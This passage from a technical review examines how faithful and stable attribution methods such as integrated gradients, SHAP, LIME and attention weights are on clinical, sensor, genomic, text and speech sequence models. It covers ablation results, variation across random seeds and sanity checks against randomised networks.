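Fan and colleagues trained StageNet, StageAttn and a transformer on each of three MIMIC-IV tasks, then applied six attribution methods to about 1,000 randomly chosen cases per task. The table shows how often each method beat a random ranking, KernelSHAP and IG on a score that combines comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Gradient-weighted attention was applied only to the six combinations of model and task that have an attention layer. GIM is the gradient method that corrects for self-repair.

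| Method | Beat random | Beat KernelSHAP | Beat IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| IG | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | – | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

IG beat the random ranking in all nine combinations, which would happen only once in 512 times if each were a coin toss. The comparisons between the best methods are less certain. A method no better than its rival would win at least seven of nine comparisons 9% of the time, and at least four of six 34% of the time. The counts therefore give moderate support for IG over KernelSHAP and hardly any for gradient-weighted attention over IG. The combinations also share patients and architectures, so they are not independent, and Fan and colleagues do not mention repeating the training with other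 random seeds.

IG's lead over KernelSHAP is more impressive because KernelSHAP and LIME resemble the test more closely, which should have helped them. Sampling error may explain why the resemblance did not help, as it probably explains KernelSHAP's poor results in Turbé and colleagues' tests. LIME used only 200 altered copies of each record. The result is evidence against KernelSHAP with a practical number of samples, but it does not show how exact Shapley values would have scored.

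Some of the models performed poorly. On length of stay, the transformer had an accuracy of 24%, compared with 59% for StageNet. Fan and colleagues think this low accuracy explains why gradient-weighted attention did badly with the transformer on that task, but it can explain only one of the two cases in which the method did worse than IG. DeepLIFT did worse than the random ranking in three cases, all on models with attention.

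Fan and colleagues did not test raw attention weights, but Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) did in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, using 48-hour intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV and its predecessor, MIMIC-III. The models predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than a week. The test replaces the highest-ranked measurements with the same patient's nearest other value of the same variable and scores how much the prediction changes. The table averages this score over tasks and datasets. Higher is better, but only scores in the same column are comparable, because any replacement changes some models' predictions more than others'.

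| Method | Transformer, binned values | Same, pretrained | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.051 | – | 0.016 |
| IG | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| Temporal saliency rescaling | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

HyMaTE combines a transformer with a state-space model, BAT attends over time and over variables, and STraTS is a transformer that embeds the raw values. Raw attention was about as good as IG on two models and far worse on the other two. Together with Fan and colleagues' results, this suggests that weighting attention by gradients matters on clinical records too, although the two studies used different models and tests. Temporal saliency rescaling, which Ismail and colleagues proposed as a remedy, beat IG on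 all five models, whereas *XTSC-Bench* found that it slightly worsened results.

The averages hide differences between tasks. For the binned transformer on MIMIC-III mortality, attention scored 0.100 and IG 0.086. When Yeo and colleagues applied the same model to later patients from MIMIC-IV, it predicted just as well and attention scored 0.097, but IG fell to 0.045. An explanation method that does well on one hospital dataset may therefore do worse on another, even if the model's performance does not change.

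The test was not neutral between the methods. Yeo and colleagues tried two baselines for IG, zeros and each variable's median, and kept the median because it gave better ablation scores. The median baseline and the test's replacement rule both leave every measurement in place and change only its value, so IG and the test measured similar things. TimeSHAP used the same replacement rule as the test but did little better than random, plausibly because it groups cells and so leaves most of the record without separate scores. All the models used a single random seed.

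Yeo and colleagues also propose a method that groups measurements into learned clinical concepts. It scored highest on four of the five models, but its training rewards it for choosing concepts whose removal changes the prediction, so the ablation test is not independent evidence in its favour.

A ranking can match clinical judgment without reflecting what the model relies on. Yeo and colleagues compared each method's ranking with SOFA, a standard score of organ failure. On STraTS, WinIT, which removes a variable's measurements over a window of time, matched SOFA best, but its ablation score was 0.032, less than half of IG's.

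### Running times in practice

Fan and colleagues estimate 300 hours for KernelSHAP and 64 hours for LIME on the same mortality predictions. They describe IG as 36% faster than LIME, and gradient-weighted attention as about 15 times faster than IG. The other figures in the table are derived from these.

| Method | All mortality predictions | One prediction |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 300 hours | 7.8 seconds |
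| LIME, 200 samples | 64 hours | 1.7 seconds |
| IG, 50 steps | 41–47 hours | 1.1–1.2 seconds |
| Gradient-weighted attention | About 3 hours | Under 0.1 seconds |

KernelSHAP and LIME are feasible for many uses on clinical time series, although Fan and colleagues conclude that they are not. A doctor who wants one explanation can wait eight seconds, and a global ranking does not need every patient. KernelSHAP would take a little over two hours to explain a random sample of 1,000. Its poor ablation scores are a better reason than its running time to avoid it on long records.

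The choice of what to score can affect the number of model runs more than the choice of method. In the wearable-sensor study described below, each input has 500 time steps and 23 channels, or 11,500 readings. Scoring every reading by Shapley value sampling with 20 random orders needs about 230,000 model runs per input. The readings belong to eight groups of sensors, and exact Shapley values for the groups would take 256 runs with a single baseline. Removing each group once takes nine runs, including one for the complete input.

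### Attention, signed scores and human evidence

Attention weights have no sign, and *Beyond Attention* (Nelson, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The study examines a transformer that uses gut bacteria to distinguish people with inflammatory bowel disease from healthy people. Each token combines a species with its abundance in the sample. The model ignores token order, so its input is strictly a set rather than a sequence. Nelson compared attention from the CLS token with IG scores for the difference between the disease and healthy logits.

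The two species with the most attention, *Staphylococcus epidermidis* and *Collinsella massiliensis*, both had negative IG scores, which means that their abundance counted towards "healthy". Of the 15 species with the most attention, four were among the 15 that IG ranked as the strongest evidence for health, one was among the 15 strongest for disease, and ten were on neither list. With roughly 1,600 species to choose from, unrelated rankings would share about 0.3 species on average, compared with the five found here. Attention therefore identified some influential species, but it did not show whether they counted towards health or disease.

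IG has its own limitation here, because it cannot show whether the model treats the absence of a common gut species as a sign of disease. Nelson's baseline keeps each species and sets its abundance to zero, so a species absent from a sample always scores zero. Nelson compared the two rankings for one trained model and did not test either by removing species.

SHAP and attention sometimes score different things. Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues (2026), in *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, used both on models that predict sepsis up to six hours ahead from hourly records of 40,336 patients with 40 variables. SHAP scores the variables, while attention helps to locate the influential periods. Their best model divides the grid of hours and variables into patches before applying attention, so a single attention weight can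 cover several variables. Comparing the two methods as rankings of variables therefore requires a rule for dividing each weight among the variables it covers.

How often a variable is measured can also affect its ranking. Nurses and monitors record heart rate and blood pressure far more often than laboratories report lactate, and the study fills the gaps with medians. If SHAP's baseline is also the median, every filled-in value scores zero. A test with two real results in 24 hours can then have nonzero scores in only two of those hours, while heart rate can have them in all 24. Attention can be biased in a similar way. If both methods rank vital signs first, part of the agreement may reflect how often hospitals measure them.

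Explanations can also be checked against human annotations, though this tests only their plausibility. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. Its final attention layer has separate weights for each code, so here the attention does depend on the class. Annotators had marked the words that justify each code in 302 summaries, 61 of which were used as the test set. The team trained every model with ten random seeds, which makes this one of the better-controlled applied comparisons.

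Attention matched the marked words better than IG did, with an average F1 of 36.6% against 31.9%. But in 21% of cases it failed to identify any words because none scored above the cutoff, compared with 5% for IG. Attention often gave high scores to punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits, which made up 32% of all tokens but only 6% of the marked evidence. In training runs where such tokens took more of the top five places, attention had lower F1 and comprehensiveness. Edin and colleagues suspect that the encoder stores information from the surrounding words at these positions, as the earlier experiments on LSTMs suggested.

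Attention and Gradient × Input often disagreed about which tokens were most important, and their errors rarely coincided. Edin and colleagues therefore multiplied the two scores, which raised F1 to 41.5%. Zeroing attention's scores for punctuation-like tokens raised its F1 only to about 40%, so the gradient does more than filter out punctuation. The product also had higher comprehensiveness than either score alone, but slightly worse sufficiency than the gradient methods. These two metrics are measured by masking tokens, but neither score is computed that way, so the metrics did not favour the product by design.

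Plausibility can mislead when a model is trained to make its attention match the annotators' marks. This training raised attention's F1 from 36.6% to 42.2%, but IG's only from 31.9% to 32.2%. If the model had begun to rely on the marked words, IG's F1 should have improved more. Edin and colleagues suggest that the training mainly corrected the attention weights and left the model's underlying logic largely unchanged.

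### Ranking the sensors on a body

Sensor studies can test a ranking of input categories directly, because a designer can leave out a whole sensor. *Multi-Method Explainability for Multi-Sensor Wearable HAR* (2025) compares group ablation, IG and Shapley value sampling on MHEALTH, a dataset of ten volunteers performing 12 activities with sensors on the chest, wrist and ankle. The LSTM classifier has an accuracy of 98.2% on two volunteers kept out of training. Ablation sets all readings from one sensor group to zero. The table shows seven of the eight groups, with Shapley ranks based on the order in which the paper lists them.

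| Sensor group | Accuracy lost when removed (points) | Share of IG | Place by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle magnetometer | 47.1 | 3.4% | 6 |
| Wrist accelerometer | 15.8 | 48.6% | 1 |
| Ankle accelerometer | 15.2 | 18.2% | 2 |
| Wrist magnetometer | 10.5 | 2.7% | 7 |
| Chest accelerometer | 10.1 | 22.2% | 3 |
| Chest ECG | 0.0 | 0.6% | 8 |
| Ankle gyroscope | −0.2 | 7.8%, with wrist gyroscope | 5 |

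The paper compares these rankings in words and describes them as broadly in agreement. A revised abstract of *Multi-Method Explainability for Multi-Sensor Wearable HAR* still cites agreement across all three methods as a reason for confidence. The rankings support that claim only for IG and Shapley values. On these seven groups, in the order the paper lists them, Kendall's tau is 0.90 between IG and Shapley values, 0.33 between Shapley values and ablation, and 0.24 between IG and ablation. For unrelated rankings of seven items, tau has a standard deviation of 0.32, so chance could explain either attribution method's agreement with ablation.

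The ankle magnetometer causes most of the disagreement. The paper suggests that it acts as a gate, a signal that matters little by itself but that the model needs to use the others. A simple gate would not cause this disagreement. For $f=g(a+b+c)$, with a baseline of 0 and every input at 1, SHAP and IG both give the gate $g$ a score of 1.5 and each other input 0.5, so the gate still ranks first.

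Differences in what the methods measured offer better explanations. IG and the Shapley values explain the score of the predicted class, but zeroing a sensor can also lower accuracy by raising another class's score. The global IG ranking uses only 16 windows for 12 activities, while the ablation covers the whole test set. In a separate IG analysis by activity, the ankle magnetometer was prominent for jogging and running, where its removal lowered accuracy by about 100 and 77 points. The zeros may also be unlike the training data. A working magnetometer always registers the Earth's magnetic field, so unless preprocessing centres the readings on zero, the model was not trained on windows in which all three channels are zero.

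The choice of explanation method affects which sensors a study recommends. The paper recommends a wrist and an ankle accelerometer as a minimal set and says they keep about 89% of the attribution, but that is the total for all three accelerometers. The two recommended ones account for 67%. The recommendation also relies on attribution scores that missed the sensor whose removal damaged the classifier most. The study did not retrain a model without the magnetometer, so it does not show whether a new model would need one. It also used only one dataset and one split of the volunteers.

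Ouyang, Chen and Epps (2026), in *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection*, did retrain. Their model uses smart glasses to detect when a person switches tasks. It reads a sequence of events of ten types, three for head movement and seven for the eyes, with their times and durations. The team left out each of 11 participants in turn, trained models with 15 random seeds each time, and averaged the scores across all 165 models.

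Ouyang and colleagues computed their scores by applying IG to the attention weights rather than the inputs. In an ordinary transformer, setting one head's attention to zero leaves the other heads and the residual connection active, so the baseline output already contains part of the prediction. To avoid this, they used a single head and removed the residual connection around it. The scores then account for the full difference between the output and a fixed baseline output of 0.424, but they apply only to a model built this way.

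They ranked the event types and trained new models on subsets of them. The figures below are areas under the ROC curve.

| Event types kept | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| All ten | 0.909 |
| Head still | 0.891 |
| Three highest-scored (all head events) | 0.906 |
| Seven lowest-scored (all eye events) | 0.776 |
| Head still, eyes not jumping, blinking | 0.900 |

This is good evidence that the high-scored events carry more information about task switches than the low-scored ones. The test is also fairly independent of the score, since retraining on event types does not resemble applying IG to attention weights. But it confirms little about the order within the top three. The start of a head movement had the second-highest score, yet adding both kinds of head movement to "head still" raised the result by only 0.015. A model retrained without the movement events can probably infer them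 from the gaps between still periods. Retraining ablation therefore cannot rule out that a model with all ten event types uses them. The study compared no other attribution method on this task, so it does not show that SHAP or raw attention would have selected worse events.

### Masking positions in DNA

Deletion curves are hard to interpret without a random control, as a recent genomic study shows. In *AttnGen*, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026) trained a convolutional network to distinguish human from worm DNA in 200-letter sequences. They ranked the positions in 3,000 sequences by the size of the gradient and masked them in order, starting with the largest. Accuracy fell from 96.9% to 82.4% with ten positions masked, to 72.2% with 50 and to 50.0% with all 200.

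The last figure would be the same for any ranking, because once every position is masked, all the inputs are identical and the model can do no better than chance between two equally common classes. The early part of the curve is more informative, because a loss of 14.5 points after masking 5% of the letters is steep. However, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi give no figures for masking in random order, so the share of the loss due to the ranking is unknown. They used one dataset and one random seed.

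Despite its name, the study does not test attention as an explanation, and its masking test used gradients instead. During training, the network does mask the positions with the lowest "attention", which is a softmax over the average entry of each letter's embedding. Because the embedding has no information about position or neighbouring letters, every occurrence of a letter in a sequence gets the same weight. These weights can rank the four letters but cannot locate a meaningful stretch of DNA.

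The table brings together the studies that report a comparison or an ablation result.

| Study | Model | Data | Agreement between methods | Ablation result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | StageNet, StageAttn, transformer | MIMIC-IV, three tasks | Not measured | IG beat KernelSHAP in 7 of 9 combinations; gradient-weighted attention beat IG in 4 of 6 |
| Yeo and colleagues | Five clinical sequence models | MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, three tasks each | Similar ablation scores for attention and IG on two of four models | IG clearly ahead of attention on the other two; TimeSHAP near random |
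| Edin and colleagues | Transformer for medical coding | Discharge summaries from MIMIC-III | Attention and Gradient × Input often chose different tokens | Their product had the highest comprehensiveness |
| Nelson | Transformer without token order | Gut bacteria, disease or healthy | 5 of attention's top 15 species on IG's two lists, 4 of them as evidence for health | None |
| *Multi-Method Explainability for Multi-Sensor Wearable HAR* | LSTM | MHEALTH, 12 activities | Tau of 0.90 between IG and Shapley values | Ankle magnetometer first, though both methods ranked it low |
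| Ouyang and colleagues | Single-head attention model | Smart glasses, 11 people | One attribution method only | After retraining, 0.906 with the top three event types and 0.776 with the bottom seven |
| Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi | Convolutional network | Human and worm DNA | One ranking tested | Accuracy down 14.5 points with 10 of 200 positions masked; no random order for comparison |

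## How rankings vary with random seed, architecture and training

An analyst needs to know how much each method's rankings vary between runs before interpreting a difference between two methods. For example, if SHAP and IG share only five of their top ten tokens on a hospital record, but two runs of SHAP also share only five, the difference between the methods may be just noise.

The same method can produce different rankings for three reasons. KernelSHAP, LIME and GradientSHAP draw random samples, so two runs on the same model give different scores. A new training seed changes the starting parameters and the order of the training examples, which produces a different model. A different architecture may compute the same predictions in another way.

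Sampling error is the only source of variation that is always noise. The scores that another seed would have given are irrelevant to what one deployed model relies on. But if the claim is general, for example that LSTMs trained on these records rely more on medication than on laboratory results, variation between seeds is also noise. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained eight models to measure this variation in attention weights.

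### Sampling noise

Sampling noise lowers the agreement between two methods even if they would match perfectly without it. Let $r_A$ be the correlation between two runs of method A on the same model, and $r_B$ the same for method B. If the noise is independent between runs, the correlation between A and B is about

$$r_{AB}\approx\rho\,\sqrt{r_A\,r_B},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the noise-free scores. Leave-one-out with a fixed replacement gives the same scores every time, so its self-correlation is 1. If KernelSHAP's is 0.5, the two methods cannot be expected to correlate above 0.71, however similar their noise-free scores are. More samples raise this ceiling.

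Rankings may also be steadier when the units ranked are larger. *More Than Words* (2021) recomputed SHAP scores ten times on text classifiers and found that sentence rankings were steadier than token rankings in most cases. Part of this difference may be due to chance, because the top quarter of a four-sentence text is one sentence, and two random rankings would have the same top sentence a quarter of the time.

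### Text classifiers that differ only in their seed

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of models that differed only in initialisation. They used BERT, RoBERTa and a compressed version of each on four datasets: SST-2, IMDB, financial headlines, and biographies labelled by profession. The models in a pair made the same prediction on 88% to 98% of test texts, and the team compared their top 25% of tokens on those texts. They also compared each trained model with a copy with its final layers reset to random values. The table gives the average Jaccard index over the 16 combinations of model and dataset. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

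| Method | Two trained models | Trained model and reset copy | Combinations where the two figures differ by at most 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 | 12 of 16 |
| IG | 0.56 | 0.50 | 7 of 16 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0 of 16 |

Two random selections, each containing a quarter of a long text's tokens, have an index of about 0.14. An index of 0.56 means that two IG rankings share 72% of their top tokens. Agreement can be much lower on a single text. On one film review that both BERT models called positive, the six tokens ranked highest by gradient for each model had only "at" and "yarn" in common.

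The agreement between trained models is well above the Jaccard index of 0.22 that Kamp and colleagues' results imply between different methods on DistilBERT. This suggests that the choice of method matters more than the seed. However, Zafar and colleagues' design makes the seed's effect look small, because only the layers on top of the pretrained encoder started from different values and training updated at most the encoder's last two layers. The KernelSHAP figure, by contrast, also includes sampling noise, which they did not measure separately.

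*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) used ten BERT models whose pretraining also began from different random weights. Rankings from ALTI, an attention-based method, were more consistent across these models than gradient rankings. This stability doesn't necessarily make ALTI more faithful, since a method that ranked tokens only by position would produce the same rankings for every model.

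How much explanations vary with the seed also depends on the task. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 transformers per dataset with different seeds and kept those with equivalent accuracy. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, without sampling. When one class of ten-word sentences contained "John" and the other "James", the explanations were almost identical across models. When the second class had a random word instead of "James", stability for that class fell to about 0.7, because its texts contained no word that marked the class.

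Loncour and colleagues correlate each model's scores with the average over the other models, which gives higher values than comparing models in pairs. If every pair has correlation $r$, each model's correlation with the average of many others is about $\sqrt r$, so 0.7 corresponds to a pairwise correlation of about 0.5. On real texts, stability differed significantly between sorting scientific abstracts by field and separating news from opinion. They attribute this to the more distinctive vocabulary of the abstracts, though the texts also differed in length and language.

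### Why redundant inputs change places

Redundancy among inputs explains many of the ranking changes between seeds. Suppose a diagnosis code $a$ and a prescription $b$ always occur together. The models $f=a$ and $f=b$ then make the same predictions on every record, and the seed may determine which one training produces. SHAP, IG and leave-one-out correctly rank $a$ first for the first model and $b$ first for the second.

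Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if equally good models rank two inputs in opposite orders, no single ranking can match every model, stay the same across seeds and order every pair of inputs. They propose averaging SHAP scores over many models and reporting ties. The average describes which inputs such models tend to use, but it may be wrong for the deployed model.

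They also propose a test for a single pair of inputs. Train $M$ models, take the difference between the two inputs' scores in each, and compute

$$Z=\frac{\bar\Delta}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt M},$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the mean difference and $\hat\sigma$ its standard deviation across models. They call the order unstable if $|Z|$ is below 1.96. With five models, the minimum they suggest, a cutoff of 2.78 from the $t$ distribution is safer. A mean difference of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a $Z$ of 2.24, which passes the first cutoff and fails the second.

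Ranking categories instead of tokens should remove some of this instability, provided the interchangeable inputs belong to the same category. Direct evidence is scarce. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studies networks that plan delivery routes rather than classify sequences. It found that gradient explanations from different seeds agreed on the top location only about half the time, but agreed on the top family of features in 63% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

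### Speech classifiers and the size of the scored unit

Sound recordings are a hard case because a few seconds contain tens of thousands of readings, each nearly redundant with its neighbours. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Interspeech 2025), Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues fine-tuned the speech transformer wav2vec2 with nine seeds per task. The tasks were identifying a speaker's gender, identifying the speaker, and classifying the action, object and location in a spoken command. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task, and the nine models for each task almost always made the same predictions.

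The team scored the inputs with the gradient, IG, LIME and ablation, using silence as the baseline where a method needed one. They measured agreement as the share of the top 20% of inputs that two models have in common, over all 36 pairs of seeds. This share would be about 0.2 by chance. They applied the methods to three forms of input: the raw waveform, a spectrogram (the strength of each frequency over time), and the output of the convolutional layers at the start of the model.

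Without any grouping, most combinations of method, task and input had a median agreement below 0.6. IG was generally the most consistent method, but its agreement was below 0.5 on most tasks. Its best result was about 0.7, for gender with the convolutional output, though agreement there varied widely between pairs. LIME's agreement was barely above chance in most cases. Sampling noise may account for much of this, but the study did not test that by repeating LIME on a single model.

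Averaging fine-grained scores within each word did not help, and agreement on the command tasks stayed below 0.6. Replacing whole words with silence made both LIME and ablation far more consistent on these tasks, though less so for location than for action and object. Removing 10 milliseconds of sound changes the output very little, so the scores are mostly small, unstable differences, and averaging them does not recover the effect of removing the whole word. These results favour group ablation over summed leave-one-out scores when the units are very small.

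Word-level removal did not give consistently reliable rankings for gender or speaker identity. Shen and colleagues suggest that the evidence for both is spread over the whole utterance, so different models can use different parts of it.

### Depth and type of model

*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* varied the depth of a transformer from 3 to 20 layers, with three seeds at each depth. The models predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements. The measurements have no particular order and the output is a number instead of a class, so the results are only indirect evidence about sequence classifiers. The models fitted about equally well at every depth.

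Rollout rankings from different seeds had a mean Spearman correlation of about 0.65 to 0.80, and GradientSHAP rankings were more stable. On average, the two methods shared 50% to 78% of their top six variables, compared with 8% by chance, but their correlation over all 72 variables was close to zero. As with tau on long texts, agreement on a few top variables barely affects the correlation. Over the full ranking, the two methods differed from each other far more than either differed between seeds.

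Depth also changes what rollout measures. The largest difference between two rows of the rollout matrix, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.17 with three layers to about 0.0000015 with 20. In a deep model, rollout therefore gives almost the same scores whichever position it starts from, so the scores in the CLS row would hardly be specific to CLS.

Changing the type of model can have a larger effect, at least on tabular data. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings on 24 datasets, using only cases where all the models made the same prediction. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In a further experiment, two neural networks had a correlation of 0.55 with each other and 0.51 with either of the other types. Retraining a neural network therefore mattered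 almost as much as switching to another type of model, which does not fit the claim in the paper's title well.

The paper's controls are also weaker than they look. Retraining the tree-based model XGBoost with a new seed gave identical rankings, probably because its default settings involve no random sampling, so the seed has no effect. The check for sampling noise repeated an exact SHAP algorithm for trees, so it did not measure noise in the logistic regression scores, which came from KernelSHAP. None of the models takes a sequence as input. For sequence classifiers, Neely and colleagues' contrast between the BiLSTM and DistilBERT remains the more relevant evidence that architecture matters.

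### Untrained networks as a control

If a ranking hardly changes when a network's weights are randomised, it probably does not reflect what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) made this a standard test. The test compares a trained network's explanation with those produced after randomising all the weights, the layers one after another, or a single layer. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) applied the test to IG on an image network and found that the rank correlation with the original scores fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised.

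In Zafar and colleagues' text classifiers, a trained model's gradient rankings matched those of the reset copy as well as they matched those of another trained model. This looks much worse, but the reset copy kept its trained encoder, and tokens were ranked by the length of the gradient vector, which has no sign. New final layers can reverse a token's effect on the class without changing that length much. KernelSHAP rankings, which depend only on the model's outputs, changed far more.

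They also found that rankings for the reset copies passed a removal test. For BERT on SST-2, removing tokens in KernelSHAP's order changed the reset copy's prediction after 26% of the tokens on average, compared with 49% in random order. They count this as a failure, but a network with random final layers still responds to some tokens more than others, and a faithful method should identify those tokens. Their advice to compare removal scores with those of an untrained model is still useful because it shows how much of a good score does not come from training.

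*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for a formal statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analyses found "active" regions. The proposed test computes a statistic $T$ for the trained network and for $B$ randomised ones, and then

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}.$$

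Twenty random networks are enough to get a p-value below 0.05. The paper's own experiments test probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes for sentiment on BERT did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT.

Choosing a statistic is harder for attributions. The paper suggests the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of interventions. If the interventions are single removals, leave-one-out scores match those effects by definition on every network, trained or random, so the p-value for leave-one-out would always be 1. A statistic about the learned content, such as the share of the total score that falls on medication, avoids this problem. The test then shows whether training raised that share above what the architecture and the make-up of the records produce alone.

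Architecture can legitimately shape an attribution, so similar rankings for a trained and an untrained network don't necessarily mean that the method is unfaithful. In an untrained LSTM with gate values near 0.5, the memory cell loses about half its content at each step, so a token ten steps before the end keeps only about a thousandth of its influence through the cell. A faithful method should therefore rank late tokens first for this network. If the trained LSTM also relies on late tokens, the method should produce similar rankings for both.

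*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the task and the images. Its tasks used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass, passed the check. An analyst who finds similar rankings for a trained and an untrained network should therefore run leave-one-out on both. If the effects of removal differ between the networks but the rankings do not, the method is at fault.

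### Deciding whether two methods differ by more than the noise

The following procedure combines these controls.

1. Decide whether the claim is about one trained model or about any model trained in the same way. Use the same baseline, output scale and aggregation rule for both methods wherever they apply.
2. Run each method that samples at random several times on one model. If it does not agree with itself clearly better than with the other method, draw more samples. For a claim about one model, no further step is necessary.
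3. For a general claim, train at least six models with different seeds and similar accuracy. Compute the average rank correlation between method A's rankings from different seeds ($r_{AA}$), the same for method B ($r_{BB}$), and the average between A's ranking from one seed and B's from another ($r_{AB}$). All three then contain the same kind of seed noise. The excess disagreement is
$$D=\tfrac12\,(r_{AA}+r_{BB})-r_{AB}.$$
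4. Swap the labels "A" and "B" within every possible subset of the seeds and recompute $D$ each time. The p-value is the share of these results that are at least as large as the original. With six seeds it can be as low as 1/32, or 0.03. With five it cannot go below 1/16, or 0.06.

In the rollout study, the self-correlations were at least 0.65 and the correlation between methods was near zero, so $D$ would be about 0.65 or more. This difference is large, but with only three seeds the smallest possible p-value is 0.25.
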